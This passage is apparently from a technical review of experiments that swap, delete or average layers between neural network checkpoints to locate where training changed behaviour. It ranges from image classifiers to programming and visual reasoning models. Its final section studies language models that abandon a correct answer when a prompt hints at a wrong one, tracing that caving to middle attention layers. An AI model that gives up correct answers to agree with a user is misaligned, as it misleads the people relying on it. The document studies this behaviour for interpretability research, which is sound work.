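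Using a later checkpoint as the weakened copy does not always do less harm. In some ResNets trained with batch normalisation (which rescales activations during training) and weight decay (which pulls weights towards zero), restoring a layer from checkpoint-1 did more harm than restoring it from checkpoint-0. The distance the weights travelled may also explain this. On CIFAR10, a few layers of the 50-layer ResNet were further from their starting weights after one epoch than at the end of training. On ImageNet, the relation between distance and harm was no longer clear.

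### Robot arms with an untrained memory

In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) re-initialised layers in agents that control a simulated robot arm. The agents learned to reach a target through reinforcement learning. All of them received camera images, and some also received the arm's joint positions. Half of the training conditions randomised the colours and textures of the scene. Each network had two convolutional layers for vision, a fully connected layer, a recurrent layer that carries information between time steps, and an output layer.

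As in the image classifiers, the later layers mostly became safe to reset after the first few epochs. In nearly all the agents, the recurrent layer could even go back to its untrained weights with little loss, although those weights had moved noticeably. One might conclude that the agents did not use their memory. Dai and colleagues checked this by holding the memory at its average value throughout each attempt:

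| Arm | Scene in training | Joint positions given | Success rate | With memory held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Plain | No | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Fetch | Randomised | No | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Fetch | Randomised | Yes | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Jaco | Plain | No | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Jaco | Randomised | Yes | 0.99 | 0.75 |

The agents trained on randomised scenes clearly used their memory. An untrained recurrent layer still carries information forward, and the trained layers around it had presumably learned to use that information. The comparison is imperfect because the resets used the best agent from each condition, while the memory test averaged over all of them. The Jaco arm trained on randomised scenes without joint positions was also an exception, as it needed every layer's trained weights. Still, an ambient layer is one whose training the network can do without, though the network may depend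 heavily on the layer itself.

### Averaging one layer

In *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) took two trained networks and replaced one layer of the first with the average of that layer's weights in both networks. This moves the layer halfway to the second network's weights, whereas a swap would replace it fully. They counted each convolution as a layer and measured the barrier, which is the modified network's loss minus the mean loss of the two originals.

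In one experiment, two 18-layer ResNets started from the same weights and received the CIFAR10 images in different orders. Averaging the whole networks produced a barrier of 2.3 at the end of training, about the loss from guessing evenly among ten classes. Averaging any single layer produced a barrier of at most 0.2. However, layers that had little effect when averaged alone could produce a large barrier when averaged together. The first seven layers of one network each had a barrier that rounded to 0.0, but averaging all seven produced a barrier of 1.4. Groups of layers produced barriers mainly when they included middle layers.

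Adilova and colleagues explain part of this with a proof for linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps between layers. If all layers but one are fixed, the output is a linear function of the remaining layer's weights, so the squared error is convex along the line between any two versions of that layer. Averaging two versions therefore gives an error no higher than the mean of their errors. But one of those versions is the one used in the complete swap, and its error may be very high, so averaging can be harmless even when the complete swap is not.

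Their experiments on vision transformers, which classify images, show how large the difference can be. Two of these models started from the same weights but were trained with different learning rates and different amounts of image distortion. Moving one model's first-layer attention input weights halfway to the other's values raised its training loss from 0.0 to 0.7, and replacing them completely raised it to 3.9. Making the same complete replacement in the other model raised its loss only from 0.1 to 0.2.

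Adilova and colleagues also ran the control that re-randomisation lacks, a random change of the same size as the swap. In the example above, moving the attention weights that far in a random direction left the loss at 0.0. Results were similar for the ResNets, and the layers sensitive to the other network's weights were the ones that Zhang and colleagues had found to be critical.

This result suggests that random noise of matching size makes a poor sham swap. The noise has so little effect that almost any real swap has a larger one, even a swap that only disrupts the fit between layers. Weights from another trained network are a stricter control. For example, a study of flattery could use a layer from a model fine-tuned for equally long on unrelated text.

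### Deleting, replacing and reordering layers

Several tests need only one network. The simplest is to delete a layer, and another is to exchange two neighbours so that they run in the opposite order. Suppose a and b are what two neighbouring layers compute, and z is the residual stream that reaches them:

original: z + a(z) + b(z + a(z))

first layer deleted: z + b(z)

neighbours interchanged: z + b(z) + a(z + b(z))

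first layer replaced by a copy of the second: z + b(z) + b(z + b(z))

If neither layer depends much on what the other writes, interchanging them leaves the sum almost unchanged. Deleting the first layer removes its contribution, and replacing it with b also adds a second contribution from b. Two layers that do quite different things can therefore be interchanged with little effect on the sum.

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and switched the order of adjacent layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The altered models kept 72 to 95 percent of the originals' top predictions without retraining. In the middle of the network, switching two adjacent layers did less harm than deleting one. Later layers may also compensate for a deletion, an effect called self-repair, so a small effect does not prove that the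 deleted layer contributed nothing. *Transformer Layers as Painters* also reports that the middle layers are surprisingly uniform, and that models can still do some kinds of tasks when layers are skipped or reordered.

The first layer was the main exception. Deleting or moving it severely damaged every model's performance, as did swapping the last two layers in some models. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding because it converts tokens into the form the rest of the network uses.

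Which layers look redundant depends on the test. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, scored pairs of layers in language models by how much replacement or interchange altered the predicted next-token probabilities. Garcia then deleted the layers that each score marked as most redundant, and measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Layer numbers here start at 0:

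| Model, layers deleted | Chosen by interchange | Chosen by replacement | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one | Layer 17: +2.5% | Layer 32: +11.2% | +6.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, three | 15, 17, 20: +10.2% | 28, 31, 32: +48.1% | +17.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one | Layer 25: +9.2% | Layer 11: +9.2% | +20.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three | 24, 25, 26: +40.3% | 9, 10, 11: +39.1% | +40.4% |

In Qwen3-8B, choosing which layers to delete by replacement worked worse than choosing at random. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacement and interchange selected entirely different layers, but deleting either set did nearly the same damage, and with three deletions both methods were only marginally better than random. The advantage of interchange in Qwen is also less certain than it looks, because Garcia restricted the choice for the three-layer result to a cluster of similar layers. When interchange was used to choose more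 spread-out layers, deleting them degraded the model by 15.3 percent, close to the random figure. Garcia recommends running both tests on the model one intends to shorten, which seems right, though the random baseline should be included too.

### What a second network adds

Deleting a layer is like swapping in a donor layer that outputs nothing, so the effect includes everything the layer does. Deleting a language model's first layer would stop it from flattering users, but also from writing sentences. If the donor is the base model, its first layer still turns tokens into usable vectors, so the swap tests only what post-training changed in that layer. Later experiments pair a post-trained model with its base model in this way to study particular behaviours.

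A second network also helps separate the effects of training from those of architecture. *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He et al., 2026) found redundant attention parts even in randomly initialised models, so being able to delete an attention part is weak evidence of what training did to it. Garcia compared checkpoints of Pythia models and found that the gap between the replacement and interchange scores grew during training. But each score comes from a single checkpoint, and identifying which layer's changes widened the gap would require moving layers between checkpoints.

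Zhang and colleagues moved layers between checkpoints, but one checkpoint was the untrained network, which has none of the trained classifier's abilities. Their critical layers are therefore the ones whose training matters for classifying images at all. Locating a narrower behaviour, such as a tendency to confuse wolves with huskies, would take a weakened copy that classifies just as well but doesn't make that mistake.

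## Swapping bands of layers between language model checkpoints

Three studies from 2026 swapped bands of layers between language model checkpoints that could all do their task reasonably well. One compared programming models trained with different rewards, another compared visual reasoning models before and after reinforcement learning, and the third compared base models with their fine-tuned versions. The programming study was the only one with a large, well-controlled gap in behaviour, and the only one to locate that gap clearly.

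### Two programming models with different rewards

Zheng and colleagues started from a 32-billion-parameter programming model from Meta that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. In one version of the experiment, the model could run Python code while it worked on a problem. The starting model didn't do this reliably, so they twice trained a model by reinforcement learning, collected its successful attempts, and fine-tuned the original model on them. All the runs they compared started from this fine-tuned checkpoint, so the preparation cannot explain the differences between them.

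Each of those runs rewarded a program according to a length threshold:

R_k = 1 if the program passes every test with an input shorter than 10^k characters, and 0 otherwise

The threshold k ranged from 2 to 6, and another run used all the tests. A brute-force program can pass tests with short inputs but often exceeds the time limit on long ones. Each run used 256 graphics cards for 16 to 44 hours.

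Zheng and colleagues then gave every model the same 123 hard problems with the full set of tests. They ordered each problem's tests by size and recorded whether a program's first failure was a wrong answer or a timeout (including running out of memory). For the version without tools, they repeated some of the training runs with three random seeds each. When the reward covered only inputs shorter than 1,000 characters, 17.3 percent of attempts timed out, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points between seeds. When it covered all the tests, 8.7 percent timed out, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Wrong answers rose from 37.5 to 49.0 percent. The gap in timeouts is several times larger than the variation between seeds, which a single pair of twins could not have shown.

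Some programs that time out are also wrong. When Zheng and colleagues gave the timed-out programs 100 times as long, only 16 to 40 percent passed every test. They asked another AI model to judge the programs that still hit a limit, and in the end reclassified 5 to 32 percent of all timeouts as wrong answers. The lenient rewards still produced more timeouts after this correction, so the behaviour gap does not depend on the labelling.

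### Moving the cut through the network

To find the layers responsible, Zheng and colleagues joined the first k layers of a strictly trained model to the remaining layers of a leniently trained one. They put the cut at k = 0, 16, 24, 32, 48 and 64, then repeated the sweep with the two models exchanged. The models have 64 layers, numbered from 0. If T(k) is the number of timeouts with the cut at k, the lenient model has T(0) timeouts, the strict model has T(64), and

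T(0) − T(64) = [T(0) − T(16)] + [T(16) − T(24)] + [T(24) − T(32)] + [T(32) − T(48)] + [T(48) − T(64)]

Each bracket is the effect of swapping one band, with strict layers before it and lenient layers after it. The brackets always add up to the whole gap because the terms in between cancel, so their sum is not evidence that the bands act independently. The reverse sweep tests each band with lenient layers before it and strict layers after it. If the bands acted independently, both sweeps would give each band the same effect, apart from noise.

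Hybrids cut at 16 and 48 differed from the nearer original model by fewer than six timeouts. In the three versions of the experiment, the models with the most lenient and the strictest rewards differed by 49 to 70 timeouts, so six is probably about a tenth of the gap. The two sweeps together also test the outer bands in both directions. For example, one hybrid has the strict model's first 16 layers in the lenient model, and another has the reverse. The outer bands' insertion and removal scores must therefore both be small, which rules out the two patterns described earlier in which a test in only one direction misses a layer's role.

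Nearly all of the shift in timeouts came from the middle layers. Swapping only layers 24 to 31, an eighth of the network, produced about half of the shift, roughly four times what those layers would contribute if every layer contributed equally. Swapping layers 16 to 47 produced all of it or slightly more. The small excess could be noise, or swapping the outer layers as well could slightly reduce the shift. Zheng and colleagues did not swap any other band of eight layers alone, or eight layers chosen at random, so the result does not show that layers 24 to 31 matter more than, for example, layers 32 to 39.

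The hybrids also retained their programming ability, solving between 32.8 and 37.4 percent of the 123 problems, a difference equivalent to fewer than six problems. As timeouts fell, wrong answers rose, just as they did between the separately trained models. If a swap had only damaged the network, the share of solved problems would have fallen.

The location of this effect could not have been read off the weights. Zheng and colleagues calculated each layer's share of the total squared change between the two models:

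share of layer l = ‖Δθ_l‖² / (‖Δθ_0‖² + … + ‖Δθ_63‖²)

Here Δθ_l is the difference between the two models' weights in layer l. An even spread would give every layer 1.56 percent. Layers 2 to 63 were all close to this figure, with layers 24 to 36 slightly above it. Only layers 0 and 1 were well below it. The first and last quarters of the network therefore together contained nearly half of the weight change, but swapping either quarter had almost no effect on timeouts.

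Zheng and colleagues tested a way to control the behaviour by changing the whole network. They took the weight difference between the lenient and strict models and used it to move the strict model further from the lenient one. When they doubled the distance, correct programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average on the medium and hard problems that both versions solved. Since the middle half of the layers accounts for the whole shift, moving only those layers might work as well and change less of the network. Zheng and colleagues suggest a related experiment, restricting reinforcement learning to some of the layers to see whether it gives a more localised direction.

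### Every combination of three bands

Li and colleagues studied models that answer questions about images. They divided the models' 28 layers into an early band (layers 0 to 9), a middle band (10 to 18) and a late band (19 to 27). For each of three published training recipes (OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and ReVisual), they swapped bands between the supervised checkpoint and the reinforcement-learning checkpoint that followed it. They tested all eight possible combinations, including the two original checkpoints, without retraining.

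The table shows two of their three measures. "Alignment" is the percentage of mathematical questions about images that a model answers correctly both from the image and from a written description of it. "Reasoning" is the percentage of text-only mathematics problems it answers correctly.

| Bands from the reinforcement-learning checkpoint | OpenMMReasoner: alignment | OpenMMReasoner: reasoning | MMR1: alignment | MMR1: reasoning | ReVisual: alignment | ReVisual: reasoning |
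|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 78 | 46 | 60 | 56 | 81 |
| Early | 57 | 73 | 56 | 79 | 56 | 85 |
| Middle | 58 | 80 | 52 | 56 | 60 | 86 |
| Late | 58 | 73 | 50 | 64 | 58 | 84 |
| Early and middle | 63 | 78 | 50 | 64 | 58 | 84 |
| Early and late | 55 | 73 | 57 | 72 | 51 | 88 |
| Middle and late | 59 | 81 | 51 | 61 | 59 | 85 |
| All | 61 | 78 | 54 | 62 | 59 | 88 |

Li and colleagues point out that the hybrids with the middle and late bands beat the supervised checkpoint in all six columns. They conclude that the improvements from reinforcement learning lie in those layers and can be transferred with them. However, the hybrids with the early and middle bands did just as well, gaining a total of 21 points across the six columns, compared with 20 for the middle and late bands. The only column in which they did not improve was reasoning in OpenMMReasoner, where the full reinforcement-learning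 model did not improve either.

Because the table is complete, there is a better way to use it. For each band, one can compare the four models that have the reinforcement-learning version with the four that have the supervised version. The other two bands appear in the same combinations on both sides. These are the differences between the two averages, in percentage points:

| Band | OpenMMReasoner: alignment | OpenMMReasoner: reasoning | MMR1: alignment | MMR1: reasoning | ReVisual: alignment | ReVisual: reasoning |
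|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | +1.5 | −2.5 | +4.5 | +9.0 | −2.25 | +2.25 |
| Middle | +4.0 | +5.0 | −0.5 | −8.0 | +3.75 | +1.25 |
| Late | 0 | −1.0 | +2.0 | 0 | −0.75 | +2.25 |

Swapping the middle band helped in two of the recipes but sharply lowered reasoning performance in MMR1. Swapping the late band made little difference in any recipe. This is some evidence that the middle layers matter, but very little that the late ones do.

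Most of these differences could be noise. All the scores in the paper's table are whole numbers, as they would be if each came from 100 questions. If so, the standard error would be 4 to 5 points for a single score and about 3 points for the averaged differences. Only two opposing effects on reasoning in MMR1, +9 and −8, would then clearly exceed the noise.

Those two effects come largely from one unusual hybrid. With only the early band from the reinforcement-learning checkpoint, MMR1 scored 79 on reasoning, while the two original checkpoints scored 60 and 62. The hybrid's insertion score is therefore (79 − 60) / (62 − 60) = 9.5. This score cannot be locating the gain from reinforcement learning, because the reinforcement-learning checkpoint itself gained only two points. The hybrid also beat the model that both checkpoints came from, which scored 63. Both checkpoints may have a fault that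 lowers their scores, such as failing to finish long answers, and mixing their layers may disrupt it. Comparing the written answers of the hybrid and the two checkpoints would be a simple way to check.

The third measure, vision, is also hard to interpret. It counts a question only if the model answers correctly with the image and incorrectly when a black rectangle replaces it. A model that became better at guessing without the image would score lower, even if it saw just as well. Reinforcement learning lowered this score in two recipes, from 47 to 42 and from 40 to 35, and raised it from 44 to 50 in the third.

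Li and colleagues also cite the freezing experiment described earlier as evidence that the middle and late layers are necessary, but its scores are much less clear than their summary:

| Model | Vision | Alignment | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised checkpoint | 34 | 21 | 26 |
| Reinforcement learning, nothing frozen | 33 | 29 | 34 |
| Early band frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 |
| Middle band frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 |
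| Late band frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 |

Freezing the late band removed two of the eight points gained in alignment and none of the eight gained in reasoning. Freezing the middle band removed neither gain, although the vision score fell. On MathVista, a public benchmark of mathematical questions about images, freezing the middle band removed the whole gain, but that gain was only 1.6 points. The evaluation used for the freezing experiments seems to have differed from the one used for the hybrids, since the same supervised checkpoint scored 78 on reasoning in the hybrid evaluation and 26 in this one.

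Even with clearer scores, freezing would test something different from swapping. If one band cannot change during training, the others can learn to compensate. So if freezing a band does no harm, training can produce the gain without changing that band, but the band may still have contributed when all the layers were free to change.

### Differences of a few thousandths

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, swapped bands of layers between base models and their supervised fine-tuned versions. Most of the models came from the OLMo 2 family, which ranges from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They report that swapping the outer layers lowers performance, while swapping the middle layers sometimes raises it slightly. Their main example is the 13-billion-parameter model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Swapping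 the first fifth of the layers lowered accuracy by 0.001, swapping the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.003.

These differences are smaller than the sampling error of an ordinary accuracy score. If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The full MMLU test has about 14,000 questions. At an accuracy of 65 percent, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 14,000), or about 0.004. The standard error of the difference between two models tested on separate sets of 14,000 questions is about 0.0057. The largest effect, 0.003, amounts to 42 questions. Zhao and colleagues used samples of at most 1,000 examples in their other analyses. If they used 1,000 for the swaps too, the standard error of one score would be 0.015 and the largest effect would be three questions.

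Testing both models on the same questions reduces this noise, as noted earlier, because only the answers that differ then count. Suppose the hybrid gains b questions that the original got wrong, and loses c that the original got right:

difference in accuracy = (b − c) / n

standard error ≈ √(b + c) / n

The precision now depends on how many answers the swap changes between right and wrong. If it changes 280 of the 14,000, with 161 gains and 119 losses, the difference in accuracy is 0.003 and its standard error is about 0.0012, so the effect is 2.5 standard errors from zero. If it changes 1,400, with 721 gains and 679 losses, the difference is still 0.003, but the standard error is about 0.0027 and the effect could easily be due to chance. The two accuracy scores alone cannot distinguish these cases, so a study of small effects needs to include b and c, or the answers to the individual questions.

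Testing more layers raises the chance of a false alarm. With a 5 percent threshold for each test, the chance of at least one false alarm in m independent tests is 1 − 0.95^m, which is 23 percent for five bands and 87 percent for 40 single layers. A graph of 40 layers that have no effect will usually contain a peak that looks significant by itself. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.01 for five bands and 0.00125 for 40 layers. In the more favourable example above, an effect of at least 0.003 would turn up by chance about 1.2 percent of the time (a p-value of about 0.012). It would pass as a single planned test but narrowly fail the threshold for five bands. An experimenter can also use half of the questions to choose the most promising band and test only that band on the other half.

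Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are small, but argue that the pattern is consistent across datasets and models. Such consistency can be good evidence. If all the bands were equivalent, the chance of the middle third beating both outer thirds on six independent datasets would be (1/3)^6, or about 0.001. However, this calculation applies only if the researchers chose the pattern beforehand and found it every time, and they report only occasional improvements from the middle layers. Results for several sizes of one model family are also not fully independent.

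MMLU was also not the most useful measure for this pair. Supervised fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to answer in the desired way, so a knowledge test may hardly distinguish the fine-tuned model from the base model. The swap experiment covered six datasets, but not the instruction-following benchmark that Zhao and colleagues used elsewhere in the paper. Testing a behaviour on which the two models differ more would help locate the responsible layers more than adding MMLU questions would.

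Their training experiment gives better evidence that the middle layers matter. They used LoRA, which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, and placed these matrices in only some fifths of the network. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5 percent when they trained only one of the inner fifths, compared with 28 percent when they trained every layer. If they used the full test of 1,319 questions, the difference is about five standard errors. In the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models, the best inner choice led by only 3 points, less than two standard errors, and they picked it after seeing the results. The experiment shows where new training works best, but not which layers account for the behaviour of the published fine-tuned models, because all the layers of those models had been trained.

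### The layers that change most

It is tempting to skip the swaps and look for the layers whose weights changed most. For small changes, the effect of swapping layer l is approximately

effect ≈ g_l · Δθ_l = |g_l| |Δθ_l| cos φ_l

Here g_l is the gradient of the behaviour measure, and φ_l is the angle between that gradient and the weight change. The size of the weight change, |Δθ_l|, is only one of the three factors. This fits the earlier finding that the image-classifier layers whose weights changed most were not consistently the critical ones.

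In the programming models, |Δθ_l| was nearly the same at almost every depth, so the difference between the middle and outer layers must have come mostly from the other factors. The changes within each layer were also spread over many directions, with the ten strongest accounting for only 10 to 19 percent of the squared change. Some of the rest is probably chance variation between the runs, which would change the weights without affecting the likelihood of timeouts.

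The other two pairs of checkpoints also give reasons for caution. In the visual reasoning models, both training stages changed the middle layers most, but the largest change in any score came from swapping the early band of MMR1. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their OLMo 2 models on another dataset, the attention weights changed most in the last layers. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the change rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to more than 0.10 in the final one. But training only the last fifth of the layers worked poorly. The smallest model scored 13.5 percent on GSM8K that way, compared with 19 percent when they trained all the layers.

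Changes in activations are no more reliable as a guide to a layer's importance. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters on six datasets covering sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They compared how much fine-tuning changed each layer's attention patterns with how important that layer was for the task.

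They estimated importance with edge attribution patching, which scores the connections between components. First, they removed the key information from each prompt, for example by masking the word "tedious" in a film review. They then estimated how much the lead of the right answer would shrink if a connection carried its value from the masked prompt:

score of the connection from u to v = | average of ∇_v L · (a_v(x) − a_v(x′)) |

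In this formula, x is the original prompt, x′ is the masked prompt, and a_v(x) − a_v(x′) is the change in the input to v when u receives the masked version. L is the lead of the right answer over its nearest rival, and ∇_v L is how fast that lead changes with the input to v. Li, Sen and colleagues took the 400 highest-scoring connections and added up their scores by layer.

The important connections clustered in a few layers, which were often not the layers whose attention had changed most. In a separate comparison, activations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the network, in every model and task. The importance scores rely on an approximation, so Li, Sen and colleagues checked them by replacing the values carried by the 400 chosen connections. Performance fell by 79 to 86 percent. Replacing 400 random connections also lowered it substantially, by 44 to 67 percent.

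These importance scores do not measure the effects of layer swaps. Li, Sen and colleagues compared two prompts within one fine-tuned model, so a connection could score highly even if the base model already had it and fine-tuning left it unchanged. Their result shows that the amount of change is a poor guide to what a model uses for a task, but not which layers would transfer the improvement if moved into the base model.

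### Important layers that a swap can miss

A layer can be essential for a task without being the reason one checkpoint does it better than another. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, looked for essential layers in four variants each of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, an instruction-tuned model, one trained on a stronger model's answers (distillation), and one trained by reinforcement learning. They deleted one layer at a time by setting its weights to zero, then tested the model on mathematics problems.

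The same layers were critical in all the variants. In Qwen, removing layer 23 did the most damage, apart from a very early layer that the model needed to write coherent text. In Llama, the critical layers were 15 and 18. Removing a critical layer lowered accuracy by 60 to 80 percent. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest drops were only 10 to 30 percent.

Qwen could still write fluently without layer 23. When asked how long it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages every 20 minutes, the base model correctly found a speed of 0.4 pages per minute and divided 120 by 0.4 to get 300 minutes. Without layer 23, the model set up the same division but gave the result as 2,400, then answered 30 hours instead of 5. At least in this example, the damage was more specific than a general breakdown of language.

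Swapping layer 23 between the base model and the one trained by reinforcement learning could still have no effect, because both hybrids would have a working layer 23. Swapping therefore can't show the role of a layer whose weights have changed in ways that don't affect the behaviour, just as it can't for the identical layers described earlier.

Nepal and colleagues conclude that post-training strengthens the structure pretraining created and does not build new reasoning layers. Their experiment supports the second claim more directly than the first. It shows that no new critical layers appeared, but removing a critical layer causes a large loss whether post-training improved that layer or only other parts of the network. Swapping the layer between checkpoints would distinguish these cases, because the trained version would raise the base model's accuracy only if the layer itself had improved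 in a way the base model could use.

In the visual reasoning experiments, swaps may have failed to reveal layers that are essential for mathematics. When Li and colleagues skipped single layers in the model that all three recipes started from, text-only mathematics depended most on the late band. That band includes layer 23, which Nepal and colleagues found to be critical in the related Qwen-2.5-7B. But exchanging the late band between the supervised and reinforcement-learning checkpoints changed the reasoning score by an average of only −1, 0 and +2.25 points in the three recipes. The scores are noisy, but one would expect such small changes if the late layers do much of the mathematical computation and reinforcement learning hardly changed how well they do it.

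## Post-training and answer biases: a swap with its controls

Zheng and colleagues traced a difference between two programming models to the middle layers, but did not swap randomly chosen layers for comparison. Gupta and colleagues included this control in their study of models that abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. Some of their controls failed, which changed what they could claim about where the behaviour comes from.

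### Measuring the effect of a hint

The models answer multiple-choice questions in two versions, one plain and one with a cue, which is a hint towards a wrong option X, such as "I think the answer is X". Gupta and colleagues say that a model caves if it answers the plain version correctly and switches to X when the cue is present. Because a caving rate misses shifts that are too small to change the answer, their swap experiments use a graded measure called susceptibility:

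S = average of [p(X with the cue) − p(X without the cue)]

Here p(X) is the probability of the letter X at the last token of the prompt, where the answer begins. If a cue raises p(X) from 0.10 to 0.30, the susceptibility on that question is 0.20, even if the model still answers correctly. The measurement includes only questions that both checkpoints answer correctly without the cue.

The trained network is the final reinforcement-learning checkpoint, and the weakened copy is the checkpoint just before it. Susceptibility to hints was slightly higher in the trained network in 12 of 13 tests, which covered two sizes of Tulu and three of OLMo. With mildly worded hints, such as a hedge or a random guess, it rose by 0.075 in Tulu-3-8B and 0.074 in OLMo-2-7B, the two models used for the swaps. With the benchmark's standard suggested-answer cue, the rise in Tulu was only 0.009, which is indistinguishable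 from zero. With two of the strongest wordings, both Tulu checkpoints followed the hint on at least 98 percent of the questions, which left almost no difference for a swap to trace. The swap experiments therefore use the milder wordings.

### Reader layers, writer layers and the middle band

To find the attention heads involved, Gupta and colleagues recorded which token each head attends to most from the last position of the prompt. A head is a reader if that token is usually the letter of the hinted option. To find writers, they replaced a head's output at the last position with its output on the plain version of the question. A head is a writer if this replacement reverses many of the switched answers and the head usually attends most to tokens other than that letter.

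There is only weak evidence that readers pick up the hint and pass it to writers, as their names suggest. A head may attend to a letter because the model is already about to choose it. Even in prompts without a cue, the readers attended most to the letter X on 22 to 47 percent of the questions that the model answered with X, compared with 4 percent of those it answered correctly. The researchers tested the route in only one model, Gemma-2-2b, where the writers also passed on the effect of three randomly chosen heads.

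The middle band is the six layers directly below the lowest reader layer. Layer numbers start at 0:

| | Tulu-3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Middle band | 10 to 15 | 12 to 17 |
| Reader layers | 16, 18, 20 | 18, 20, 21 |
| Writer layer | 17 | None separate (the main writer is also a reader, in layer 18) |

The division has exceptions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta trained from the same base model as Tulu, two of the weaker writers are in layer 15, inside the middle band.

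### What a pattern swap exchanges

The output of an attention head at position i is a weighted sum over that position and the earlier ones:

output_i = A_i1 V z_1 + A_i2 V z_2 + … + A_ii V z_i

A_ij is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, z_j is the (normalised) residual stream at position j, and V is the matrix that determines what the head copies from that position. The attention pattern is the full set of shares A_ij. Gupta and colleagues ran the same prompt through both checkpoints and saved the patterns. They then reran each checkpoint with the other's patterns at every head and position in the chosen layers. Everything else, including V, came from the receiving checkpoint's weights.

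A pattern swap differs from both a weight swap and an output patch. The donor's attention pattern in layer 12 depends on the donor's residual stream, and therefore on all of its weights below that layer. Suppose reinforcement learning had changed only the feed-forward part of layer 5, which made later heads attend more to the hint. Exchanging the patterns of layers 10 to 15 would then transfer the behaviour, even though those layers have the same weights in both checkpoints. A successful pattern swap shows where a difference in attention affects the answer, but training may have changed the weights elsewhere.

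### What the swaps moved

The researchers score a swap by M, the share of the susceptibility gap that the swap closes. M is an insertion score when the earlier checkpoint receives patterns from the later one, and a removal score when the swap runs in the other direction.

| Layers whose patterns were exchanged | Tulu: removal | Tulu: insertion | OLMo: removal | OLMo: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
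| Middle band | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Reader layers | −0.29 | −0.27 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Writer layer | 0.68 | 0.64 | – | – |
| Middle band and writer layer | 0.88 | 0.89 | – | – |
| 20 random sets of six layers | All within ±0.3 | All within ±0.3 | All within ±0.3 | All within ±0.3 |

The middle-band scores come from 57 questions for Tulu and 54 for OLMo, and all four confidence intervals exclude zero. The models still answered all the plain versions correctly with the middle band's patterns swapped, so the swap did not change susceptibility by impairing their ability to answer the questions.

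Gupta and colleagues also swapped the queries and keys that determine the attention pattern. Each position has a query vector q and a key vector k, and A_ij is proportional to exp(q_i·k_j / √d), where d is the dimension of these vectors. Swapping the queries and keys together gives exactly the same result as swapping the pattern, as expected. Swapping only the queries gave scores of 0.50 and 0.46 in Tulu and 0.57 and 0.54 in OLMo. Swapping only the keys gave 0.45 and 0.35 in Tulu and 0.22 and 0.24 in OLMo. Most of the transferred difference in OLMo therefore lies in the queries.

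In Tulu, a much simpler change worked as well as exchanging the queries. The researchers averaged the difference between the two checkpoints' queries at the last position and added this fixed vector in each layer of the middle band. It scored 0.51 and 0.50, while random vectors of the same length scored −0.05 to 0.00. In OLMo, the fixed vector scored only 0.23 and 0.24, below the threshold of 0.3 they had set in advance, so the change in OLMo's queries depends more on the particular question.

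### The first controls and the writer layer

Before running the swaps, Gupta and colleagues decided to call the middle band special only if it moved more than twice as much of the gap as the strongest control set with no middle-band or reader layers. In Tulu, this required every such control to score below about 0.36. Ten sets scored between −0.29 and 0.14, but two random Tulu sets scored between 0.63 and 0.74, about as much as the middle band. The middle band therefore did not meet the criterion in Tulu.

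Both of those sets contained layer 17, the writer layer. The researchers noticed this only after seeing the results, so they ran a second wave of controls with new rules fixed beforehand. Layer 17 alone moved about two-thirds of the gap. They also drew 20 new random sets for each model, leaving out the middle band, the reader layers and the writer layer. They tested these sets in both directions, and all 80 scores were within ±0.3.

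Removing every suspect layer from the random sets makes the test easier to pass, but the test still rules out a lot. In Tulu, 22 layers remain to draw from, and each should appear in five or six of the 20 sets. If the patterns of any one of these layers could move most of the gap alone, some of the sets would almost certainly have scored highly. However, the second wave used the same questions as the first, so it does not test the explanation about layer 17 on new data.

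Together, the two waves support a broader claim than the original one, which is that the difference in attention affects Tulu's answer somewhere in layers 10 to 17, and the middle band has no special status within that range. The scores also suggest that the middle band and the writer layer are parts of one route. Separately they account for 0.72 and 0.68 of the gap in the removal direction, but together they account for only 0.88, well below the sum of 1.40. This overlap is expected because the donor's pattern in layer 17 already reflects what its middle band wrote into the residual stream, so layer 17 may only relay a difference that arises earlier.

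### The reversed result in Tulu's reader layers

Exchanging the reader layers in Tulu moved each checkpoint away from its donor, with a score of −0.29. At least one of the ten clean controls scored that low or lower, so the result is weak evidence that reinforcement learning made these layers resist the hint and that the rest of the network outweighed them. In a related experiment, the susceptibility gap in Tulu was about 0.06. If it was similar here, the reversal amounts to less than two percentage points of probability.

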